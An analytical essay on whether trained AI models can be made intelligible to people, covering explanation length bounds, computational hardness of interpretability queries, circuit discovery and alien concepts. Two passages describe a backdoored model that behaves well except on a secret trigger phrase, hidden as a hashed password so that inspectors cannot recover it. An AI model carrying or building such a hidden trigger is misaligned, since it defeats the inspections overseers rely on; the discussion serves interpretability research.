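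Years of study further increase what a person can follow, because they build chunks that no diagram can give a beginner. A mathematics student spends months learning what a derivative is, then uses it as one idea among several in a longer argument. Chess grandmasters have even learned new ideas from the game-playing network AlphaZero. The experiments on explanations could hardly have detected this kind of learning, because they mostly gave members of the public a single short session. They measured how well people follow an explanation the first time they see it. That is a fair test for a warning message, but a very harsh one for a science, which people normally study for years.

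No one person could read all the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Sarkar estimates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years, which is about a hundred careers of forty years each. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, would take one person over 40 years to check at 30 seconds an image, but a team of fifty could do it in about 300 days.

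Sarkar calls such datasets "fundamentally unknowable at human scale". For ImageNet this seems too strong, since many research projects are bigger than fifty people for 300 days. Finding problems also doesn't require looking at everything. ImageNet contained offensive labels for pictures of real people, which went unnoticed for years until researchers thought to look for that sort of problem.

When labour is divided, specialists can know every part of an answer without anyone knowing the whole. King (2026) gives an example in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. In 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil, blood thickness and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes. No publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome, although the evidence was already in print. Specialists understood the separate pieces, but nobody had noticed the hypothesis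 because no one can read and integrate all the relevant papers.

At one weight a second for eight hours a day, a thousand people could read the billion-weight model in about five weeks, but each would know only a million weights and not how they interact with the rest. For the group to understand the model, someone would have to combine what they learned, using summaries short enough for one person to follow. These summaries are also chunks, and if one leaves out a relation that matters, the person combining them will miss it, however carefully everyone else has worked.

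### Which limit the premise needs

Premise 2 cannot rely on the limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once. Nearly every proof, engine and legal code exceeds that limit of four chunks, yet people follow them by working slowly and writing things down. The definition of an intelligible answer already allows a person reasonable time, teaching and tools, so the premise has to concern at least what someone could follow after years of study.

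Even that may not be enough for the argument, because "people" can mean each person separately or a community whose members understand different parts. If it means each person separately, premise 2 is fairly easy to believe, since some answers about a large model could well take longer than one person's career to follow. But premise 3, that an answer people cannot follow is of no use to them, is then hard to defend, because airline passengers benefit every day from calculations that other people can follow but they could not.

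If "people" means a community, premise 3 is more plausible, since nobody at all would be able to follow the answer. But premise 2 is then much harder to prove, because it means there is some important answer that no team could follow, however large and well trained, and whatever software it used. The argument works only if "people" has the same meaning in both premises, so it requires a limit on what communities can follow.

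Nobody has measured that limit. Length alone is unlikely to set it, because a team can divide up a long answer. A more serious obstacle would be an answer whose parts interact so closely that no part can be summarised accurately without including most of the others. One person would then have to consider all the parts together, as in the five-way problem, but could not break the task into a series of subtractions. Whether important questions about trained models have answers like that depends on how the models work and how far their behaviour can be compressed, so experiments on human memory cannot settle it.

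## When a faithful explanation cannot be short

Some things have no short description, and mathematicians have a precise measure of this. If a good model's behaviour is one of these things, no short explanation can cover all of it. Two recent papers prove versions of this claim. They matter for premise 2 only if answering some important question about a model requires a full explanation and people cannot follow long ones.

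### The shortest description

The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but a program of about 60 characters can print it. Suppose someone instead tosses a coin two million times and writes down the results as 0s and 1s. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than that string can print it, because the tosses have no pattern for a program to use.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It is low for a long string that repeats "01" and almost always high for an equally long record of fair coin tosses. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

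Strings without patterns are by far the most common. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> different strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> programs shorter than *n*−10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A string's complexity can exceed its length by at most a constant, since a program can always contain the whole string and print it.

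Changing the programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. A program in one language will run in another with a translator attached, and the translator's length is the same for every program. The constant is negligible for long strings but not for short ones.

For models, the useful measure is conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the output from a given input. The answer to "What is 3,812 + 9,907?" has low conditional complexity because a short addition program can compute it from the question.

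### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The environment is complex, meaning that the right outputs have high complexity even given the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- The explanation of the model is completely faithful.
- People can interpret the explanation.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so they replace it with shortness, which they treat as a necessary condition for it.

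Under Suzuki and Wang's strict definition, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed interpretation program can use its text to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the model gives to any output on any input. For a precision of 10 binary digits, the result must be within 1/1,024 of the true probability. Without the requirement to calculate these probabilities, someone could name the models "model 1", "model 2" and so on, and each name would identify a model's behaviour without describing it. The definition concerns outputs, but Suzuki and Wang point out that the same limit applies to an explanation of every internal step, because one can add the model's internal activations to its output and repeat the argument.

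They measure performance by the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right output. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024.

For a single input, with an explanation *m* bits long, the theorem is:

loss + *m* + 2 log₂(*m* + 1) ≥ complexity + *c*

The complexity is that of the correct output given the input, and *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

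The proof rebuilds the right output from the explanation. The interpretation program turns the explanation into a probability for every possible output. The line from 0 to 1 is then divided into segments, one for each output, each as wide as that output's probability. Any number inside the right output's segment identifies that output. The narrower the segment, the more digits the number needs. The number of digits is about equal to the loss, with at most four extra in Suzuki and Wang's version.

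Anyone with the explanation and this number can find the segment and read off the right output. The explanation, the number and some fixed decoding software therefore form a program that produces the right output, and this program must be at least as long as the shortest one that does so. The logarithm in the formula accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the number begins, and the constant accounts for the fixed software.

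If the right output has a complexity of 600 bits and the model's loss on it is 250 bits, then, ignoring the constant, *m* + 2 log₂(*m* + 1) must be at least 350, so the explanation needs about 333 bits. At 7 bits per ASCII character, that is 48 characters, or less than a line of print.

This limit is weak because an output's complexity can't be much greater than its length. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of one output to be much longer than the output itself. For a chatbot's 500-word reply, the required length is at most about 500 words, which anyone who can read the reply can also read.

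The limit is much stronger for a global explanation, which covers every input. Suzuki and Wang say only that a global explanation must be longer than any explanation for a single input, up to a constant. But their theorem also applies to many outputs treated as one long output. Suppose the answers to a million questions have nothing in common, so that their complexities add up to 600 million bits, and the losses add up to 250 million. A global explanation supplies the probabilities for all million answers, so it needs about 350 million bits. A person reading day and night at the speed Suzuki and Wang use would take about a month to finish it.

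The table compares these cases with two others. All figures are in bits and leave the constant aside.

| Right outputs | Complexity | Model's loss | Minimum length of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 600 | 250 | about 333 |
| A million unrelated answers | 600 million | 250 million | about 350 million |
| A million sums, given the questions | a few hundred at most | 0 | a few hundred at most |
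| 600 coin tosses | about 600 | 600 | about 0 |

A million addition problems need no more explanation than one, because the same rule produces all the answers. A long record of fair coin tosses is complex, but no model can predict the tosses, so even the best model's loss is as large as the record's complexity. "Heads and tails are equally likely" fully explains that model.

A long explanation is therefore necessary only when the complexity of the right outputs is much greater than the model's loss. Suzuki and Wang prove that this can happen by giving an extreme example, an environment where the right output is always the same long, patternless string. A perfect model has no loss in this environment, and a complete explanation of it has to contain the string.

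A date of birth within a given century takes about 15 bits to specify. A model that had learned the birth dates of a million people would contain about 15 million bits of information about them, and unless the dates follow some pattern, no complete explanation of the model could be shorter than that.

### Explanations that are only approximately right

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) also considers explanations that contain errors. Rao defines an AI system as a function and an explanation as another function that approximates it. The explanation's complexity must be below a threshold that represents how much a person can understand.

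Rao's main result is that any explanation simpler than the model by more than a constant must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation by more than that constant. The result nearly restates the definition of complexity, and it guarantees only one disagreement, which may not matter.

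From this, Rao infers that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. That follows if a single wrong prediction counts as more than negligible error, but not if error is averaged over all inputs, because one mistake in a billion is negligible for most purposes.

A stronger result is that random functions can't be summarised well. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a million possible combinations, and a random function assigns each one an answer by coin toss. Rao's argument shows that any explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but that can't be right, since an explanation that listed three quarters of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about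 an eighth of the inputs.

Rao also studies smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually as their inputs change. Such a function can be described by dividing each input's range into, say, ten intervals and giving one value for each combination of intervals. This takes 10 values for one input and 10 billion for ten inputs. Rao concludes that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain, but these counts apply only to a method that works for every smooth function, and other methods may give much shorter descriptions. For example, the average of a thousand numbers is a smooth function with a thousand inputs, and it takes one line to describe. Rao offers a lower bound to show that the growth is unavoidable, but a function that always returns the same number meets the stated conditions and has an exact one-line explanation.

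Some of Rao's other results are more encouraging. Real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have inputs. If data with 1,000 inputs vary in only about 10 ways, the exponent in the description's length is about 10 instead of 1,000.

Explanations can also be very short if they cover only a small neighbourhood of one input. Suppose a credit score changes by at most one point for every $100 of income, and an applicant who earns $50,000 has a score of 700. The explanation "anyone otherwise identical who earns within $100 of $50,000 would score about 700" is short and accurate, but it doesn't explain why the applicant's score is 700.

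### Long but usable, short but baffling

The step from "long" to "not interpretable" is the weakest part of Suzuki and Wang's argument. They discuss the objection that people can understand a long explanation if it is regular, like the million repetitions of "01". They reply that any regular explanation has a short equivalent, which the theorem already rules out. This is correct, but some long explanations are irregular and still easy to use. For example, a telephone directory has no short equivalent, but people can look up numbers in it without memorizing the whole directory.

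A complete explanation of the model that stores a million birth dates might be like this, with a page on how the model finds the right entry and then a very long table. People could follow it, because the entries don't interact and a reader needs only one at a time.

Short explanations can also be useless. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of its games and a training algorithm, without any human games. Both are simple to describe, but the trained networks are large and play better than any person. A computer given the rules, the algorithm, the settings and the random seed could repeat the training and calculate every probability. Those inputs would be a completely faithful explanation under Suzuki and Wang's definition, and quite a short one, but a chess player couldn't learn from them why the network sacrificed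 a bishop.

The same method does not give a short explanation of an ordinary language model, because the explanation would have to include the training text.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the original files but don't obviously make their contents easier to understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a measure of explanation length that partly addresses the problem. It adds the length needed to describe a model's parts and their arrangement to the length needed to interpret the parts. A compact description of the parts therefore does little to reduce the total if each part is very hard to interpret.

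How long an explanation must be also depends on what the reader already knows. In the theorem, the reader's knowledge is part of the interpretation program, which can be any size. If the program contained the model's weights, a single character would be a completely faithful explanation. The theorem would still be true, but only because the constant would be billions of bits long.

Education has a similar effect on people. For a reader with any fixed amount of knowledge, a good model of a complex enough environment still needs a long explanation. But the theorem gives no figure for a particular model and person.

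### A quantity that nobody can calculate

Applying the theorem to a real model would require an estimate of how complex its environment is, but no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above some enormous number of bits, such as a trillion. If the number is large enough, this program is shorter than that many bits. But the program prints the string, so the string's complexity must also be below that number, which is a contradiction.

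Anyone can show that a file's complexity is low by compressing it and measuring the result, but showing that it is high is much harder. Finzi and colleagues cite Chaitin's 1974 theorem that every formal system of mathematics has a limit above which nobody can use it to prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string, even though nearly all strings have a complexity close to their length. They say this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, compared with terabytes of information in the leading AI models. A few thousand bits is roughly a paragraph of English, so nobody can prove that a particular trained model needs a book-length explanation, even if it does.

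Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They also concede that the conflict they describe would disappear if a short program could produce the right outputs. They doubt that such a program exists, because no program could generate text well enough before large language models.

Decades of work on language did not produce a short program that writes well, but this is only modest evidence that none exists, because people can easily fail to find one. The number of facts in the world is a better reason to think that such a program would have to be long. A model that answers questions about people, places and books has to store a great deal that does not follow from the other facts it stores. However, much of this may be information that people can look up.

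### Whether a regular world makes models simple

Optimists can reply that models could not learn at all if the world were not compressible. According to one "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method can be accurate on every possible problem. If every way of labelling a dataset were equally likely, almost none of the labellings would be compressible, and the labels a model had seen would be no guide to the rest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives evidence for the optimists' view by using neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. It finds that the labels are highly compressible and that the networks themselves tend towards solutions of low complexity.

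Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise define structure as compressibility, and argue that models generalise to the extent that they learn the world's structure. In their example, a long record of an idealised pendulum's positions reduces to an equation and a starting position and speed. A model that succeeds on inputs it has never seen has presumably learned regularities of this sort, and people might be able to learn them too.

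This reply shows that random functions are a poor guide to trained models. But something highly compressible can still be long after compression. A trillion bits compressed to a thousandth of their size would still be a billion bits, which would take about three months of reading without sleep.

Models can also be more complex than the process that produced their data. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Anyone with enough computing power can predict the grid's distant future by applying the rule repeatedly. Someone with less has to learn what objects appear, such as stationary blocks and "gliders" that move across the grid, and what happens when they collide. This knowledge takes much longer to write down than the rule.

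The same thing can happen with text. A novelist can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues define the epiplexity of data as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from it. They consider every program that predicts the data within a given time limit and choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected loss. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and its expected loss measures the part of the data that looks random to the observer.

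Finzi and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to predict the state of a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life many steps ahead. With limited computing power, the best networks predicted the final state directly, and at first they learned more structure as computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, networks that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, and the measured structure fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule. Finzi and colleagues think this is unusual, and they expect more computing power to reveal more structure when the data is natural and the computing power is realistic.

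In measurements of web text, chess games and small images, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information, and over 99% of the information in the images was random. An explanation of a model can leave out randomness that the model never learned to predict. But the amount of structure usually grows with the size of the dataset, because a network can learn finer patterns from more data. Leaving out the randomness therefore shortens an explanation but doesn't limit how long it can get.

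### Explaining only what matters

Suzuki and Wang's theorem limits the most ambitious kind of understanding, which is being able to work out from an explanation exactly what a model would do on any input. Few important questions require this. For example, "Is it safe to deploy?" has a yes-or-no answer, and the theorem sets no minimum length for the justification, because the justification doesn't have to let anyone recalculate all the model's probabilities.

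Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Another option is to replace the model with a simpler, less accurate one. In the earlier example, a model with a loss of 500 bits instead of 250 would need an explanation of only about 87 bits. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on nearly faithful explanations to future work.

Suzuki and Wang show that a simple model can come very close to matching an environment that is very complex to describe exactly. They start with a simple set of probabilities and choose one output whose shortest description is extremely long. They then raise that output's probability by a minute amount and lower another's by the same amount. The same change to a model's own probabilities would make any completely faithful explanation extremely long, because the explanation would have to identify the chosen output. A short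 explanation that ignored the change would still be almost exactly right.

Whether people can safely ignore such a detail depends on what it is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* treats faithfulness as relative to the choice of data and error measure, so an explanation can be faithful on ordinary inputs and fail on others. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains one secret phrase of 100 tokens. An explanation that leaves out the phrase is correct for almost every input, but not for the ones that matter most. Finding the phrase would be hard, but including it would lengthen the explanation only slightly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the phrase takes about 1,560 bits to write down, or some 223 ASCII characters.

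## Questions that take too long to compute

Some questions about a model have one-word answers that take too much computation to find. Suppose a model decides on loans from 20 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant has a job. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible applicants, and a laptop can run a small model on all of them. With 300 inputs there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can check them all, so answering a question about every possible applicant requires a method that doesn't go through them one by one. For some questions, computer scientists have good reason to think that no method is always fast enough.

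### Easy to check, hard to find

Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Checking a proposed group is much easier, because it contains only 44,850 pairs.

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the number of steps grows as the cube of the size, a problem of size 300 takes about 27 million steps. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method solves, and NP contains those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give us one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete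 if it also belongs to NP, as the friends problem does.

Other questions are about every case. "Would the model refuse everyone who has a debt and no job?" belongs to the class coNP. One counterexample proves that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that it is yes. The class Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> includes questions such as "Are there three inputs that guarantee a refusal, whatever the others are?" Even checking a proposed set of three means considering every way to fill in the rest. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many possible applicants the model would accept.

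All the hardness results below assume that P and NP are different, or something similar. This was still unproved in early December 2026, though Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe it. They add that even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a shortcut fast enough to use. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out a method much faster than trying every case, though that method might still be too slow.

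In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related result about counting. They showed that no procedure built only from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers in a polynomial number of steps. To find the permanent, you pick one number from each row, no two from the same column, multiply them together, and add up the products for all possible picks. This is as hard as any problem in #P. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the result the year's most important in the field so far. The result leaves open whether some other kind of algorithm could count quickly.

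### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how hard it is to explain one decision of a model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Suppose a model accepts any applicant with at least three yeses among five answers, and someone with four yeses applies. The paper's three main queries are:

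- What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip the output? For this applicant it is two.
- What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the others are? Any three of the four yeses will do.
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? If only the first answer is fixed, at yes, then 11 of the 16 ways do.

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on one path, and a decision tree is the special case where branches never rejoin. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network with additional layers between input and output. The table gives their results, including one for checking whether a proposed set of inputs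 determines the output.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that settles it | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| Check that a given set settles it | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
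| Count of completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The smallest change that alters a perceptron's output is easy to find because each input affects the total separately. One can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would push the total towards the threshold, then flip them in that order until the output changes. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Such a network can reproduce any logical formula, because a unit that multiplies its input by −1 and adds 1 computes "not", and a unit that adds up *n* inputs, subtracts *n* − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 computes "and". Counting the inputs that a multilayer network accepts is therefore at least as hard as counting the ways to make a formula true, a standard #P-complete problem.

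These results support the common view that neural networks are harder to interpret than decision trees and linear models, but some queries about these supposedly interpretable models are also hard. Finding the smallest set of inputs that determines the output is NP-complete even for decision trees. Exact counting is #P-complete for perceptrons, although a fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. No such method exists for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

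Depth matters less than one might expect, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues needed a finer classification and another unproved assumption to show that the smallest change is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in those with 36.

Small changes to a query can make it much harder or easier to compute. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) discusses a decision tree that labels images as "0" or "1". A polynomial-time method can find a set of pixels that determines the label and from which no single pixel can be dropped. This set has to determine the label for every possible pattern in the remaining pixels, including pictures of cats. An explanation restricted to real images of the two digits would be more relevant to a user who cares only about those, but it requires a second model to recognise them, and if that model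 is a neural network, the query can become NP-hard.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a change that helps. Suppose a model refuses only people who have a debt and no job, and that all four combinations of debt and job are equally common. Consider an accepted applicant with a debt and a job. If we choose both her answers at random, the model still accepts in three cases out of four. If we fix her debt and choose only her job status at random, it accepts in one case out of two. Fixing one more input can therefore make the model less likely to reach the same decision, which makes it hard to search for a good set of inputs one step at a time.

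This never happens when the chance of getting the same decision is averaged over all applicants. In the same example, fixing the debt raises that average from 62.5% to 75%. A program can therefore start with all the inputs and drop them one by one for as long as the average stays high enough. Bassan and colleagues prove that this search takes polynomial time even for neural networks if the average is over a fixed dataset, but that the same search for a single decision remains NP-hard. The result is a set from which nothing more can be dropped, though it isn't always the smallest one and guarantees nothing about any particular applicant.

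### Finding a circuit

The queries so far concern only a model's inputs and output. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies questions about which neurons are responsible for the model's output. Its proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of the transformers used in language models.

| What to find or check | For one given input | For every input |
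|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that gives the same output on its own | NP-complete | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every circuit able to do the job | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Neurons active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | polynomial time | left open |
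| A circuit that does the job and contains one neuron known to be essential | polynomial time | left open |

Accepting approximate answers to the first three queries in the table does not help. If standard assumptions hold, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size, and no fast method can be right with high probability on every network.

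Most of the hard queries stay hard even when one aspect of the network is kept small. Adolfi and colleagues tested many such aspects, including the number of layers, the largest weight and the size of the circuit. One exception is the question of whether the output stays the same when neurons from a small group are removed. For a group of ten neurons, a computer can test all 1,024 combinations.

Finding a circuit with one essential neuron takes only a short search. Suppose the neurons are put in any order. Removing none of them leaves the output unchanged, and we can assume that removing all of them changes it. Somewhere in between, removing one more neuron must change the output. A binary search finds that point by removing the first half of the neurons, then the first quarter or first three quarters depending on the result, and so on. For a million neurons this takes about 20 tests.

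A circuit that this search finds may still contain many unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network with six parts, one of which could do the whole job alone. A five-part circuit that includes that part still qualifies, because removing that part breaks the circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One well-known program tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those that hardly affect the behaviour. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problem of finding a circuit with no superfluous neurons. It is well suited, however, to finding circuits with at least one essential neuron. The difference between the table's two columns also matters, since a circuit can match the network on every tested input and fail on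 others.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues set out to find circuits that provably match the network on more than a list of examples. Their method feeds the same input to the whole network and a candidate circuit. A verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, then checks whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount on any image made by slightly changing the pixels of a given one. The method starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match.

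The usual method tests a circuit on the images themselves. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, this took a third of a second, but only 19% of the circuits it found matched the network throughout the neighbourhood. The provable method took about ten minutes, and all of its circuits matched. They were only slightly larger, at about 16 neurons on average instead of 13. On the other three networks, between 10% and 47% of the circuits found by the usual method matched throughout the neighbourhood.

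These networks are tiny. The digit network has 31 neurons and 10,479 weights and other adjustable numbers, while a language model with 7 billion weights has over 600,000 times as many. In the other three networks, Hadad and colleagues treated whole image filters as the components, giving 8, 48 and 72 components. The largest network took about 50 minutes per circuit. Each guarantee also covers only inputs close to three images, which falls far short of covering every input. Verification is itself NP-hard, so the method may not scale, although verifiers are improving quickly.

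Even when one circuit is proven to match the network, other circuits may also match it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how researchers find structurally different circuits for the same behaviour when they change the prompts or the search settings. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses part of this problem with guarantees about whether a circuit will change when the dataset changes.

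### When the only way is to run it

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle. He calls a process computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes about as much computation as running it.

Wolfram's best-known examples resemble the Game of Life but have a single row of cells. In the one he calls Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Starting from a single cell, only two cells are on after 1,024 steps, each 1,024 places from the start, and a mathematician can work this out without simulating the steps. Rule 30 is barely more complicated, but it produces a pattern that looks largely random, and Wolfram argued that it has no such shortcut.

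Irreducibility concerns the length of one run, whereas the theorems of Barceló and Adolfi concern searches through a huge number of inputs or circuits. A single pass through a neural network is short, so someone who wants to know how a loan model treats one applicant can just run it and doesn't need a shortcut. But they can't learn from that run whether any of 2<sup>300</sup> possible applicants would get a different result. The hardness theorems are also proven for whole families of models, given standard assumptions, while the claim that a particular process is irreducible is usually a conjecture.

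Irreducibility may matter more for AI agents that work for hours, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones. The only way to find out exactly what such an agent will do at the end of a long task might be to let it do the task. People could still predict a lot about its behavior. Even under Rule 30, the pattern cannot spread by more than one cell per step in either direction. Similarly, an agent without access to a bank account cannot withdraw money from it, however unpredictable the rest of its work is.

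### How hard real networks are

A worst-case theorem rules out a fast method that works on every network. To prove such a theorem, researchers only need to show that some networks are hard to analyze, and they usually construct these networks to encode a problem already known to be hard. Networks trained on loan records or web text aren't built this way, and they may be much easier to analyze. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work identify what makes a model hard to interpret in practice.

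Other NP-hard problems give grounds for optimism. Programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true work well on many practical problems, although the general problem is NP-complete. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world problems that would still need P to equal NP. Every NP-complete circuit query can be translated into such a formula, so researchers could try the same programs on these queries. Finding a small circuit that works for every input is probably too hard for such a translation.

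Adolfi and colleagues are less optimistic. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes these queries easy, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that differ from one another or don't match the network. This evidence seems fairly weak, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem and two different circuits can both be correct. Training can also make the search easier, as it did with the sparse models of Gao and colleagues.

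Many users don't need the exact answer. Someone who has been refused a loan wants a change that would work and that they can make, and it doesn't matter much if a slightly smaller one exists. Once a program proposes a change, anyone can check that it works by running the model again. The difficulty is more serious for someone who needs to know that no small change would flip the output, for example because criminals will be looking for one. Failing to find such a change doesn't prove that none exists.

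The worst case also becomes more relevant if somebody makes a network hard to analyse on purpose. Since networks can reproduce any logical formula, a developer could build one with a secret trigger phrase, as described earlier, and make the phrase a long random password. The network would need to store only a scrambled version of the password to check the input against, as websites do. An inspector who could read every weight would still have to break the scrambling to find the password. Basu and Sabin report that AI has not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption, so this should be very hard even in late 2026. But an inspector who recognised the password check could remove it without finding the password.

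### A limit for machines too

The amount of computation these questions require limits machines as much as people. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could search every combination of only about 20 more yes-or-no inputs. Quantum computers would not solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions at once, according to the motto above *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). A very capable AI system might find better methods than people have, but people could then run those methods on their own computers.

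Such queries therefore don't show that human comprehension is limited. They also give little support to premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, that some important question has no answer people can follow, because an answer like "Changing these two inputs flips the decision" is easy to follow however long it took to find. Claims about every input support the premise better. "No input makes the model do this" is also a short sentence, but the only proof might be a list of cases far too long for anyone to read. If a computer can produce and check that list, the remaining question is whether people can rely on a proof they cannot follow. If the list is too long even for computers, a more intelligent reader couldn't check it either.

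This also distinguishes hard queries from Christiano's inaccessible information, which a model has but people cannot extract. In the password example, the model cannot reveal the password because it contains only the scrambled version. The developer who chose the password knows it and could tell anyone in a few words.

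## Whether some concepts are beyond any human mind

Researchers could find a concept inside a model but never be able to learn what it meant, however good their teachers were. By contrast, a secret password may be impossible to find, but anyone can understand it once somebody reveals it. If a model's most important behaviour depended on concepts that nobody could learn, premise 2 of the pessimistic argument would be true even for short explanations that took no time to compute.

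### Defining alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the problem with sets. *C*<sub>M</sub> contains the concepts a machine uses, and *C*<sub>H</sub> those a human interpreter understands. If every concept in *C*<sub>M</sub> is also in *C*<sub>H</sub>, the interpreter can immediately understand everything the machine uses. Otherwise, the interpreter lacks the concepts in the difference, written *C*<sub>M</sub> \ *C*<sub>H</sub>, but may be able to learn some of them through effort, translation or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts, *C*<sub>A</sub>, which affect what the model does but which nobody can translate into human terms.

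Suppose a medical model uses 1,000 concepts. Doctors already have 900 of them and can learn another 95, but they cannot learn the last five. Those five might hardly matter, or they might affect every diagnosis.

The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important in a model's behaviour, and the weak principle is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict both principles to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define, and allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

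They consider the weak principle essential to mechanistic interpretability. They argue that if people can't understand most of a model's concepts, it is unclear how the research could proceed, and that a convincing disproof of the principle should make researchers consider working on something else. This seems right for anyone who hopes to explain whole models. But someone who wants to find and remove one dangerous mechanism only needs to understand that mechanism, which may be possible even if most of the model is incomprehensible.

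Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either principle, but philosophers and scientists have long debated what humans can understand, and several of their arguments are relevant here.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The principle closely resembles a view of David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for founding the quantum theory of computation. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, interviewed him about the reasoning, which has roughly four steps:

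1. Explanations consist of knowledge, which is a kind of information.
2. Physical objects can process information in only one basic way, the kind of computation that Alan Turing described.
3. Human brains, like ordinary computers, can carry out any such computation, given the right program and enough memory and time.
4. People can add memory and speed by using writing, computers and perhaps one day brain implants.

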